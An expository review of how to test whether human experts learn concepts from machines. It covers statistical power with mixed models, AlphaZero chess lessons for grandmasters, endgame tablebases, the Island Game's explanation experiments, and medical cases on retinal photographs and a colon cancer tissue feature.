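With four puzzles per concept and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the 74 puzzles become about 118, spread over 30 concepts. (In a before-and-after comparison, ρ should describe how far the gains go together. A concept that is simply difficult lowers both scores and does little harm.)

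Adding more puzzles on the same concepts eventually stops helping. With thirteen concepts and a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of puzzles would give no more information than 13/0.2 = 65 independent ones, which is still short of 74.

### Why more players can't replace more concepts

Large samples of people can have the same problem. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe a trial of a new therapy for depression, where the researcher wants conclusions that hold for other patients and other therapists. If only three therapists deliver the new treatment, adding a thousand patients won't show whether those three are unusually good. In a teaching experiment, the concepts correspond to the therapists.

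*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power calculations fail in experiments like this because they treat participants as the only source of random variation. Results also vary with the choice of test materials.

A *mixed model* allows for both. It treats people and concepts as samples from larger groups, which makes their differences *random effects*. For player *p* and concept *c*, one version is

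$$\log\frac{P(\text{solved})}{1-P(\text{solved})}=a+\tau T+u_p+v_pT+w_c+x_cT$$

*T* is 1 if the player was taught the concept and 0 otherwise, and τ is the average benefit of teaching. Players can differ in strength (*u*) and in how much they benefit from a lesson (*v*). Concepts can differ in how easy they are (*w*) and in how well they can be taught (*x*). If several players solve the same puzzles, the model should also have a term for each puzzle.

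When every player is taught a random half of the concepts, differences in strength and difficulty largely cancel out. The differences in benefit don't. In percentage points, the standard error of the average benefit is roughly

$$SE^2\approx\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C}+\frac{9{,}640}{N}$$

where *P* is the number of players, *C* the number of concepts and *N* the total number of attempts on the post-test. σ_P and σ_C are the standard deviations of the benefit across players and across concepts. The last term is the luck in individual attempts, for success rates of 47% and 37%.

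Nobody has measured σ_P or σ_C for chess concepts. Suppose they are 10 and 15 points, and each player solves four puzzles per concept.

| Players | Concepts | Total attempts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 15.2 points |
| 40 | 4 | 640 | 8.6 points |
| 400 | 4 | 6,400 | 7.6 points |
| 4 | 40 | 640 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 40 | 6,400 | 3.1 points |

An experiment in which four players each study forty concepts estimates the benefit more precisely than one in which four hundred players each study the same four, and it needs only a tenth as many attempts. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across concepts, the standard error with four concepts can't fall below 15/√4 = 7.5 points, however many people take part. If the true benefit is 10 points, the power then can't rise above about 27%.

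The size of the experiment depends on the claim. Under the same assumptions, the designs in the next table have about 80% power to detect a 10-point advantage of taught over untaught concepts.

| Claim | Players | Concepts | Post-test puzzles per player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These players benefited from lessons on these concepts | 4 | 12 | 192 |
| Grandmasters benefit from lessons on these concepts | 24 | 12 | 48 |
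| Grandmasters benefit from lessons on concepts of this kind | 42 | 42 | 48 |

In the last design, each player is tested on 12 of the 42 concepts and taught six of them. At ten minutes per puzzle, 48 puzzles take eight hours and 192 take 32 hours. Pre-tests and lessons would add to these times. The numbers depend on σ_P and σ_C, which a pilot study should try to estimate.

The AlphaZero experiment can't supply those estimates, because only one player was taught each concept. If a player gained a lot on one concept, either the concept was easy to teach or it suited that player. Teaching each concept to several players could distinguish these explanations. Mixed models also need more than four players to work well. With only four, the software may estimate that the players don't differ, which makes the average look more certain than it is.

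*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers replicating a study should use new test materials as well as new people, and often more of them than the original study used. If a team gave the published AlphaZero puzzles to other grandmasters, it would learn whether the result depended on the original four players, but not whether it depended on those puzzles.

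### The case for studying a few people closely

Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that the usual advice to recruit more people is mistaken, because larger samples don't fix weak measurement, weak theories or poor control over experimental conditions. They prefer to make many observations of each person and treat each person as a replication of the whole experiment. In their simulations of response times, this approach had high power, while the large-sample design had lower power and gave less definite conclusions.

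*Replications in Comparative Cognition*, on the study of animal minds, points out that Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve came from research with very few participants, as did many experiments on perception. In *Less Is More*, Normand (2016) calls reliance on comparing groups psychology's most fundamental problem. He recommends studying individuals intensively, as researchers do in multiple-baseline designs.

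Averages can hide what matters in teaching, such as who improved and who didn't. If two of four grandmasters improve by 40 points and the other two by none, the average gain is 20, though no player gained 20. An experimenter with enough data on each player would see both groups.

A few individual successes can even support a modest claim about other experts. Suppose four randomly chosen grandmasters each take a test long enough to show clearly whether they have learned a concept, and all four have. If fewer than 47% of grandmasters could learn it, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time. So the experimenter can say that probably at least about half of grandmasters can learn this concept. It would take 14 successes out of 14 to raise that figure to 80%.

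It is hard to collect enough data from each person. A single player would need to attempt about 150 puzzles, which would take about 25 hours, to detect a difference between 25% and 47% with 80% power. Detecting a difference between 37% and 47% would take about 760 puzzles and 127 hours. A participant in a perception experiment can respond to the same flash of light a thousand times, but a grandmaster can learn a concept only once, and each new attempt requires another good puzzle. Measuring one person well therefore requires many concepts and many puzzles, and a team with only a dozen puzzles per player can't claim the benefits Smith and Little describe.

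*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that small samples remain a problem even when participants are rare or testing is expensive, because most underpowered studies miss real effects and some of their positive results are false. On this view, an experiment with four grandmasters and 103 attempts is unlikely to add much insight.

That seems too harsh for the AlphaZero study, which also showed that the method could produce puzzles hard enough for world champions. But it is a good reason not to repeat the study at the same size. A team with access to only four grandmasters should use more puzzles, randomly choose the concepts to teach, and limit its claims to those players.

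### Club players as substitutes

Recruiting 42 club players is much easier than recruiting 42 grandmasters, but Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that teaching works for things learners can do with guidance but not yet alone. A concept that depends on seeing a queen trade five moves ahead may be too hard for a club player even with guidance. Schut and colleagues also say that players below the top level may need a teaching method other than solved examples.

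If the experiment failed with club players, we could conclude little about grandmasters, because the club players may have understood the idea but been unable to calculate the moves that make it work.

Success with club players would also be ambiguous, because they have more to learn, and a lesson that helps them may contain nothing new to a grandmaster. If they improve after studying a position in which AlphaZero provokes a pawn move in front of the enemy king, they may just have learned an idea that every grandmaster already knows.

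However, weaker players don't necessarily gain more from good information. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, offered high-quality advice to chess players at tournaments in Lebanon. The weakest players had the most to gain in theory, but players tended to stick with their first idea and ignore the advice, and the weakest lost the most by doing so. Taking advice on one decision is different from learning a concept, but this result is a reason not to assume that an effect found in amateurs will simply be smaller in experts.

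Club players are more useful for testing the method. They can show whether a sham lesson is convincing, whether the puzzles are flawed, and whether explanations work better than bare solutions. They can also give a first estimate of how much the benefit varies between concepts, though this may differ for grandmasters.

A better compromise in chess would be to teach the same concepts to groups of players rated around 2000, 2300 and 2600, using puzzles that none of the groups finds too easy or too hard. If teaching raised their puzzle scores by 4, 8 and 12 points respectively, the concepts would seem to suit stronger players, and it would be worth asking top grandmasters to take part. If the gains were 12, 8 and 4 points instead, the strongest players might already know most of the lesson. Each group would have to be large enough to measure these differences, and the trend could still change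 at the highest level.

### Results picked out afterwards

When the overall result of a small experiment is unclear, the player or concept that did best may have done so by chance. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that chance findings become more common as a design becomes more complex, especially without a correction for multiple tests. If the lessons did nothing, thirteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success about half the time.

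The usual correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the thirteen concepts would need a p-value below 0.004. With four puzzles in each phase, even a rise from 0 to 4 out of 4 has a two-sided p-value of only 0.03, so no concept in the AlphaZero experiment could have passed on its own. With ten puzzles in each phase, a rise from 0 to 7 out of 10 would pass.

Drawing conclusions from subgroups chosen after the fact, such as the high performers in the fault-finding experiment by Ai and colleagues, is just as risky. With four grandmasters, any subgroup is one or two people, and researchers can always find a reason why the youngest or most aggressive player learned the most.

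A mixed model can reduce this temptation by pulling extreme results towards the average. On the concept that included the bishop move to g5, one grandmaster rose from 0 to 2 out of 4, a gain of 50 points. The average gain across all thirteen concepts was about 21 points. With so few puzzles, luck alone gives a concept's gain a standard deviation of about 33 points. If the true gains vary between concepts by 15 points, as in the example above, only 17% of the difference from the average should be taken seriously:

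$$21+0.17\times(50-21)\approx 26$$

The best guess for that concept's gain is then 26 points, about half the observed 50 and only 5 points above the average.

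## Why are games with computable best moves used so often?

Research on machine-derived concepts often uses games, mainly because a computer can find the right answers in some of them. An experiment that needs hundreds of new puzzles also needs the right answer to each one, and for most skilled work nobody has those answers.

Researchers use the word "optimal" loosely, though. Schut and colleagues call AlphaZero's chosen lines optimal, although nobody has proved that they are.

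| Task | Where the answers come from | How far to trust them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noughts and crosses; chess endings with few pieces | A computer has worked through every position | Proved, under the rules of the game |
| Small decision tasks such as Web of Cash | A computer has worked out the average result of every choice | Proved best on average, for the stated odds and costs |
| Full games of chess and Go | A strong engine has searched part of the game | Probably very good, but unproved |

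When a game's best moves can be computed, researchers can tell for certain whether a player has made a mistake, such as a losing move in a solved chess ending. AlphaZero's moves are a less certain standard, because a grandmaster who disagrees with it is probably wrong but may have found a better move.

### Working backwards from the end

*Backward induction* finds the best move by starting with finished games and working back one move at a time. In this noughts and crosses position, it is cross's turn, and A, B and C mark the three empty squares.

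| A | X | B |
| :-: | :-: | :-: |
| O | C | O |
| X | O | X |

Only six continuations are possible.

| Cross plays | Nought replies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | Cross takes C and wins |
| A | C | Nought wins |
| B | A | Cross takes C and wins |
| B | C | Nought wins |
| C | A | Cross takes B and wins |
| C | B | Cross takes A and wins |

The computer first finds nought's best reply to each move. After A or B, nought takes C and completes the middle row, so both moves are worth −1 to cross. After C, cross wins whatever nought does, so C is worth +1 and is the best move. A beginner might well prefer A, which threatens to complete two lines, but nought wins before cross can complete either.

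Some decision tasks have chance instead of an opponent, and the computer then averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose a player can accept a sure 10 points or follow a route that is equally likely to end at +48 or −48, and can give up 1 point to see the end of the route first. Without looking, the best choice is the sure 10. A player who looks will get 48 half the time and take the sure 10 otherwise, which averages 29, or 28 after subtracting the point for looking. Not looking therefore lowers the best average score by 18 points. Callaway and colleagues used the same method to calculate the value of every possible planning step in Web of Cash, working from the last decision back to the first.

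A *tablebase* for chess endings lists every possible position with certain pieces and the outcome of each. The program that builds it starts with the checkmates, which are lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The number of rounds needed to mark a position as won shows how many moves the win takes.

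*Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes an early example that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977, covering the about four million positions of king and queen against king and rook. *6-man Chess and Zugzwangs* (Bleicher and Haworth) describes chess with six pieces, counting the kings, as essentially solved, though a full game starts with 32 pieces.

### Michie's chess endings

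*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a project for the US Army's behavioural research institute. Donald Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie wanted programs to extract concepts from complete databases, including some on problems too complex for any expert, and then teach those concepts to experts. They chose chess endings for "reasons of economy and ease of control".

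One of these endings was two bishops against a knight. Chess books held that the player with the knight could survive with a defensive set-up named after the chess writers Kling and Horwitz. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win even against that set-up. A. J. Roycroft, an endgame scholar and magazine editor, studied the ending and then took a test on it. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he mastered at least part of it, but not all.

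This attempt already had the main features of the later experiments. An expert tried to learn something a machine had found and people had got wrong, and the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it had only one participant and no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much he would have learned from ordinary study.

Michie also saw that a correct answer may not teach people anything. Michie (1982) discusses decision trees that a program called ID3 learned for rook against knight, covering patterns that chess masters recognise easily but that are impossible in practice to program by hand. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow in principle, but Ai and colleagues note that chess experts struggled to understand trees of this kind because they were so complex.

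A tablebase requires an enormous memory and almost no calculation, while a program that searches ahead from each position needs little memory but a great deal of calculation. People can do neither, so any method they use must lie between the two, in what Michie called the *human window*. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino) analyses chess endings in terms of this trade-off. For a teaching experiment, someone therefore still has to find a concept in the machine's answers that people can use with the memory and calculation they have.

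### What the experimenter gains

In the AlphaZero experiment, AlphaZero both taught the grandmasters and supplied the answers used to score them. If it chose a bad move, a grandmaster who had learned to choose it too would have gained a point. In a solved game, the best moves are known, so the experimenter can check the machine's moves as well as the learner's.

The experimenter can also check whether the concept is true by applying it to every position in the table. Suppose a rule for some ending gives a winning move in 96% of 30,000 won positions. The rule is good but has exceptions, and the 1,200 positions where it fails can be used as foils. Without the table, a false rule could look sound for a long time, as the chess books' assessment of two bishops against a knight did.

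New test items are easy to produce. In chess, for example, a *zugzwang* is a position in which having to move is a disadvantage. A program can find these by comparing the outcome of the same position with each side to move, and Bleicher and Haworth searched the available six-piece chess endgame tables for them. An experimenter who wanted to teach zugzwang could draw different positions for the pre-test, the lesson, the post-test and a delayed test. Tiny games provide fewer test items. Noughts and crosses has only 765 essentially different positions, and most of them are no use for testing any given idea.

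Finally, the table gives experimenters some control over difficulty, because it shows how many moves away the win is. That number is only a rough guide to what people find hard. A win in twelve obvious moves may be easier to find than a win in three that starts with a sacrifice, so it is still useful to test the difficulty on pilot solvers.

This depends on the software being correct. Michie and Hayes-Michie stress the need to validate a table, and the only method they knew was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. They spent five months debugging a chess program that used the bishops-and-knight table after moving it to new computers, partly because the old and new machines stored bytes in different orders.

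### Scoring the choices

A computed optimum also gives scores a natural scale. The relative score is

$$\text{relative score}=100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random}}{\text{optimal}-\text{random}}$$

where "random" and "optimal" are the average results of choosing at random and of playing perfectly. If random choice earns 5 points, optimal play earns 45 and a learner earns 35, the relative score is 100 × 30/40 = 75. A learner who earned only 1 point would score −10, worse than chance.

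The relative score puts different games on one scale. In a second game, where random choice earns 10 and optimal play 20, a learner who earns 16 has a relative score of 60. But each point in that game moves the relative score by 10, compared with 2.5 in the first, so luck affects a learner's score more. Games in which random play does almost as well as perfect play therefore make poor tests.

For single moves, there are two common ways to score. *Agreement scoring* gives credit only for the machine's own move. *Value-lost scoring* subtracts the value of the learner's move from the value of the best one. Suppose an engine estimates these chances of winning after three possible moves:

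| Move | Chance of winning | Credit for agreement | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The engine's choice | 61% | 1 | 0 points |
| A close alternative | 60% | 0 | 1 point |
| A blunder | 25% | 0 | 36 points |

Agreement scoring treats the close alternative and the blunder as equally wrong. It can even penalise someone who has learned the concept perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a *pair* is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A good rule for cross is to make two pairs while leaving nought with none, because nought can then block only one of them. Here it is cross's turn again:

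| X | O | |
| :-: | :-: | :-: |
| A | X | |
| B | | O |

Playing A threatens to complete the left column and the middle row, while playing B threatens the left column and a diagonal. Nought has no threat of its own in either case, so both moves force a win equally fast. If the program chooses A and the answer key lists only that move, a learner who applies the rule and plays B is marked wrong. If half of the test positions had two equally good moves like this, a perfect learner who chose between them at random would score only 75% on average.

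The experimenter still has to decide how to value a move. Michie and Hayes-Michie's tables listed whether White wins and in how many moves. A learner who wins in 24 moves when 20 would have been enough has lost nothing if only the result matters, but has lost four moves if speed matters too.

Value-lost scoring can also fail to show whether someone has learned the concept. Suppose one learner finds the concept's move in 10 of 20 positions and loses 30 points in each of the others, for an average loss of 15. A second learner finds it in only 4 positions but loses 2 points in each of the other 16, for an average loss of 1.6. The second learner plays better chess, but the first shows more evidence of having learned the concept. The simplest remedy is to choose positions where one move is clearly better than the rest and report both scores. With a tablebase, the experimenter can pick positions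 that have exactly one winning move.

### The Island Game

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, which defined the explanatory effect, used a solved game to find out when a machine's explanations help. Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with noughts and crosses, on undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. None showed a consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils.

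The *Island Game* is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries one or more symbols for resources. Two players take turns claiming a territory, and the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource wins. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares of the original board. Three of the eight winning lines are now islands, and the other five are resources. Every position and every best move carries over, but people can no longer see the lines.

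A program called MIPlain learned to win at noughts and crosses by playing the game. It produced three rules, which depend on how many moves the player needs to win.

| Type of position | What the rule tells the player to do |
| --- | --- |
| Win in one move | Complete a line |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then reach a position that wins in two |

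Participants learned the rules of the game and what a pair is, then took a pre-test with five positions of each type. In the lesson, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions. Everyone found out which move was right. The machine-taught group also saw an explanation based on MIPlain's rules, in words and pictures, of why one move worked and the other failed. The post-test used the pre-test positions again, rotated and flipped. This repetition isn't a weakness, because participants hadn't seen the answers to the pre-test and both groups had the same chance to benefit from it.

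Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people for their main sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed the 58 whose pre-test scores were within one standard deviation of the average, with 29 in each group.

The explanations helped with wins in two moves, where the machine-taught group did better than the self-study group (p = .028), but made no significant difference to wins in one move. For wins in three moves, the two groups started at the same level, and the machine-taught group got worse after the lesson (p = .005). It isn't entirely clear whether this p-value compares the group with the self-study group or with its own earlier score, but the paper's summary says that such explanations led to significantly worse performance than learning unaided.

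The harm is better supported than the benefit. The usual correction for testing three types of position lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .017, and only the harm meets it. The lack of a detected effect on one-move wins is weak evidence that there is none, because a study with groups of 29 could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, was too small to help because only nine entered the analysis, two in self-study and seven in the machine-taught group.

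An overall score might have hidden this. If people given explanations solve one more two-move win but one fewer three-move win, the average effect is zero. Ai and colleagues could measure the two effects separately because the game's solution shows exactly how far each position is from a win.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed the *cognitive window* to explain these results, and they put numbers on both of its conditions, simplicity and saved effort.

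They measure simplicity by counting how many sets of rules a learner would have to choose between. If there are *m* templates for a rule, *p* basic terms to fill them with and up to *j* conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is

$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. MIPlain's strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' descriptions of their own play that the online workers could manage two rules and the students four.

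They measure effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A board takes 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Trying out a move takes 34, because the person has to hold the question, the old board and the new one. They compare the total number of symbols needed to use a rule with the total for a bare solution, which uses only the legal moves and the ability to recognise a win. For one-move wins, the machine's rule is the bare solution, so it saves no effort. For two-move wins, the person counts pairs instead of looking ahead.

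A long explanation could do harm if people remember only part of it. Ai and colleagues blame partial knowledge for the fall in three-move wins. This can happen even with the shorter rule, as in the first position above. Squares A, B and C all give cross two pairs, but only C also leaves nought with none. Someone who remembers "make two pairs" and forgets the rest has no reason to prefer C, and will lose if they play A or B. Someone with no rule might notice nought's threat and block it.

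The account is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The window's limits of two and four rules came from the same results that the window is supposed to explain. There were only three types of position, and the three-move wins also had the longest explanations and were the hardest to begin with. A stronger test would teach the same strategy in a form that fits the window and a form that doesn't. The later merge sort experiment by Ai and colleagues is consistent with the account, but it was too small to add much support.

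The written descriptions add some evidence. None of the 86 attempts to describe the three-move strategy was good. Ai and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved descriptions of the two-move strategy. Among students, 9 of 23 descriptions from the machine-taught group were good, compared with 1 of 9 from the self-study group. But among online workers, the counts were 2 of 37 and 1 of 33, which is no real difference.

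### When the best move isn't enough

An optimal move may have no concept behind it. After the work on two bishops against a knight, Michie and Hayes-Michie turned to queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Every move was correct, but some may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. If people fail to learn from such examples, the experimenter can't tell whether they missed a concept or there was none to find. As a precaution, the experimenter can first look for a short rule that reproduces the endgame table's moves in positions that weren't used to find the rule.

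Several concepts may also recommend the same move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may prefer one line to another for many conceptual reasons. In the first position, square C both blocks nought's row and makes two pairs, so a player who only knows how to block will get it right. In the second position, nought threatens nothing, so knowing how to block doesn't help. Knowing the best move in every position makes it easier to find test positions like the second, but the experimenter still has to think of the rival concepts.

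Some tasks are also too large to solve exactly, including the flight-planning game that Callaway and colleagues used. They set the 100 mark with a strategy that checks final destinations until one exceeds a threshold and otherwise takes the best one found. They tuned the threshold to make this strategy score as high as possible, but a better strategy may exist. If the true optimum in the earlier example were 55 instead of 45, the learner's relative score would be 60, not 75.

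Tasks that a computer can solve completely are often so small that their best strategies are simple or already familiar. In full chess and Go, machines are more likely to use ideas that experts don't know, but nobody can prove which moves are best. Chess endings with five or six pieces partly avoid this trade-off, because their best moves have been proved and grandmasters still don't understand some of them. But a concept from one ending may be useless in the rest of chess.

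When only an engine's answer is available, researchers can keep the positions where different engines choose the same best move, even after a longer search, and where that move leads by a wide margin. Recording the moves people chose, not just whether they were marked right, lets researchers rescore the test if a stronger engine later gives a different answer.

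## Do results from games hold in medicine, science and other open-ended work?

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A researcher can check a chess engine's answer by running another engine, but a doctor who doubts a machine's assessment of a tumour may have to wait years to see what happens to the patient, and even then may not find out whether the machine was right. Chess also has a long history, which gives a fairly clear picture of what people already know.

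Experiments with games rely on several such properties, and each one causes a different problem when it's missing.

| What games provide | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | A concept can stop being true between the lesson and the test, for example when a new treatment changes which patients survive |
| An answer key | Agreement with the machine may be the only score available, even where the machine is wrong |
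| Quick feedback | Learners can't correct their mistakes during the lesson, and the experiment may take years |
| Cheap new cases | The experimenter runs out of held-out items and can't build foils |
| A stable population of cases | A concept learned from one hospital's patients may fail on another's |
| A long record of what people know | Nobody can tell whether the concept was new |

Few kinds of work lack all six. Mathematics has fixed rules, and some medical questions have answers on file.

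### When agreement means a shared mistake

The hardest problem is the lack of an answer key, because people can learn the machine's errors. Suppose a machine labels 100 scans as dangerous or harmless and gets 80 right. A doctor sorts the same kind of scans before and after a lesson based on the machine's answers.

| | Doctor right where the machine is right (80 scans) | Doctor right where the machine is wrong (20 scans) | Agreement with the machine | Correct answers |
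| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 12 | 68 | 72 |
| After | 68 | 2 | 86 | 70 |

After the lesson, the doctor agrees with the machine on 18 more scans but is right about two fewer. An experimenter who could measure only agreement would call the lesson a success. To detect the drop in accuracy, the experimenter would need outside evidence about the 20 scans the machine got wrong, and nobody knows in advance which scans those are.

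The AlphaZero experiment had the same problem, but AlphaZero is probably wrong much less often than a medical system trained on a few thousand images. Researchers outside games have four main substitutes for an answer key, each with its own weaknesses: later outcomes, agreement between independent experts, images altered to change only the proposed feature, and formal proof. The first example below is a medical experiment that didn't need a substitute.

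### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists look for disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They can't normally tell from these photographs whether a patient is male or female, but image-recognition networks can. This skill has little medical use, but it is convenient for an experiment on learning because people's answers can be checked against patient records, without relying on the machine.

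In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then used two methods to see what it relied on. One highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced the network's answer. The other changes a photograph until the network rates it as more typically male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a sharper edge around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used such pictures to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes.

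Nine of the 14 passed a check on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine passed a second check on another 400. Male eyes had more vessel branches, more branching points and a greater total length of vessels. They also had more vessel coverage in the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

The other nine show how easily a lesson could have taught mistakes. Male optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.12 in the next 400, which was no longer statistically significant. If the researchers had taught doctors straight from the pictures, the doctors might have learned several differences that don't exist. It's unclear whether the network had picked up false patterns or the researchers had misread what it was doing.

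The teaching experiment had 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each test, they saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a male eye and one of a female eye, and chose the male one without being told whether they were right. The lesson between the tests took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers highlighted.

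| | Pre-test | Practice with feedback | Post-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about 50%, the score expected from guessing. The study had no untrained control group, but this matters less than usual because people who are guessing and get no feedback are unlikely to gain 14 points just by retaking the test.

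The lack of a self-study control is more serious, because participants saw 50 pairs with the answers marked and might have learned as much from them without hearing about the machine's features.

The sizes of the differences give some reason to suspect this. If male and female eyes differ by *d* standard deviations on some feature, and the feature follows a bell curve in each sex, then a person who measures it perfectly will choose correctly from a pair with probability

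$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The number of branching points had the largest difference in the 400 photographs, with *d* = 0.30, which gives only 58%. Combining all five features gives about 65% if they are unrelated. Three of them measure much the same thing, so the real figure is probably lower.

Yet participants averaged 66%. They may have picked up something from the marked pairs that wasn't on the researchers' list. People may also judge blood vessels better than the software measured them, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences than the 400 did. Testing a group that practised on the marked pairs without the presentation would show how much the machine's features added.

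Delavari and colleagues point out that people ended up about as accurate as the network, and consider this consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from it. The two scores are comparable because the network's accuracy score, AUC, is the probability that it rates a random male eye as more male than a random female eye, which is what the test with pairs measures in people. The network scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. But people and a network can be equally accurate while getting different photographs right, so the better check is whether they make mistakes on the same pairs.

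The lesson also used only some of the information in the photographs. Other networks, trained on far more images, have reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97.

It's unknown whether the skill would carry over to an ordinary clinic, because the researchers had removed photographs of diseased eyes. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. People taught on healthy eyes might also do worse on diseased ones. Diseased eyes may also contain different clues to sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes show sex differences beyond those known in healthy eyes. That study trained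 networks, and no later study appears to have taught people the task.

### Changing only the proposed feature

Altered images could show whether participants use the features they were taught. An experimenter could take a photograph, darken only the ring around the optic disc, and ask again which eye is a man's. If trained people now choose that eye more often and untrained people don't, the training has taught them to use the ring.

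Darkening the ring in the photograph shows whether people rely on it, but not whether they are right to. The patient's sex doesn't change, so the altered photograph has no correct answer of its own. In chess, the experimenter can move one pawn and have an engine work out the best move in the new position.

The alteration must also change nothing else. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a system that adds signs of disease to retinal images or removes them. Experts couldn't distinguish its photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance at spotting its artificial cross-sectional scans. In *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, which used a different generator, a senior grader correctly sorted every real and generated photograph, but a junior grader recognised only 28% of the generated ones.

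Those graders noticed unnaturally straight or angular vessels that branched illogically. Such flaws would be especially harmful in the sex-recognition task, since four of the five features concern blood vessels. An ophthalmologist might react to the strange branching but seem to be using the taught feature. To guard against this, the experimenter could use the same tool to make an equally large but irrelevant change to other photographs, and subtract its effect.

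A generator can also change features that usually occur with the one requested. If men in the training photographs tended to have both more vessels and a darker ring, asking for more vessels may darken the ring too. Editing a small area by hand avoids this, but works only for simple features.

### A tumour feature that pathologists learned

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a system that predicted patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. To find out what the system relied on, the researchers had a program group small patches of tissue that looked alike. The group most strongly linked to high predicted risk showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People could recognise this *tumor adipose feature*, or TAF, with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy.

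That accuracy measures agreement with the machine's grouping, so people could have scored well even if the feature was unrelated to patients' outcomes. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) used survival as an outside check.

Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of gastrointestinal disease, studied and discussed the machine's example patches. They practised on some archived cases to align their judgements. Then each examined all the available slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They classified TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

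They chose the same one of the four categories for 72% of patients. On whether TAF was widespread, they agreed for 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If each pathologist called TAF widespread in a fifth of patients, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). They agreed 90% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. This matches the published value (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). L'Imperio and colleagues compare it with published kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for judging whether a tumour has invaded blood or lymph vessels, a sign that pathologists already use.

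Agreement between experts shows that they apply a feature consistently, but they can all make the same mistake. These two had also discussed the examples and calibrated their judgements together, so their agreement doesn't show that a pathologist elsewhere could learn TAF from the same images. Testing that would require separately training experts who have never met.

The survival results are better evidence that the feature matters. Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). The paper's main measure is the *hazard ratio*, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with widespread TAF had 1.87 times the death rate of patients without TAF (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85).

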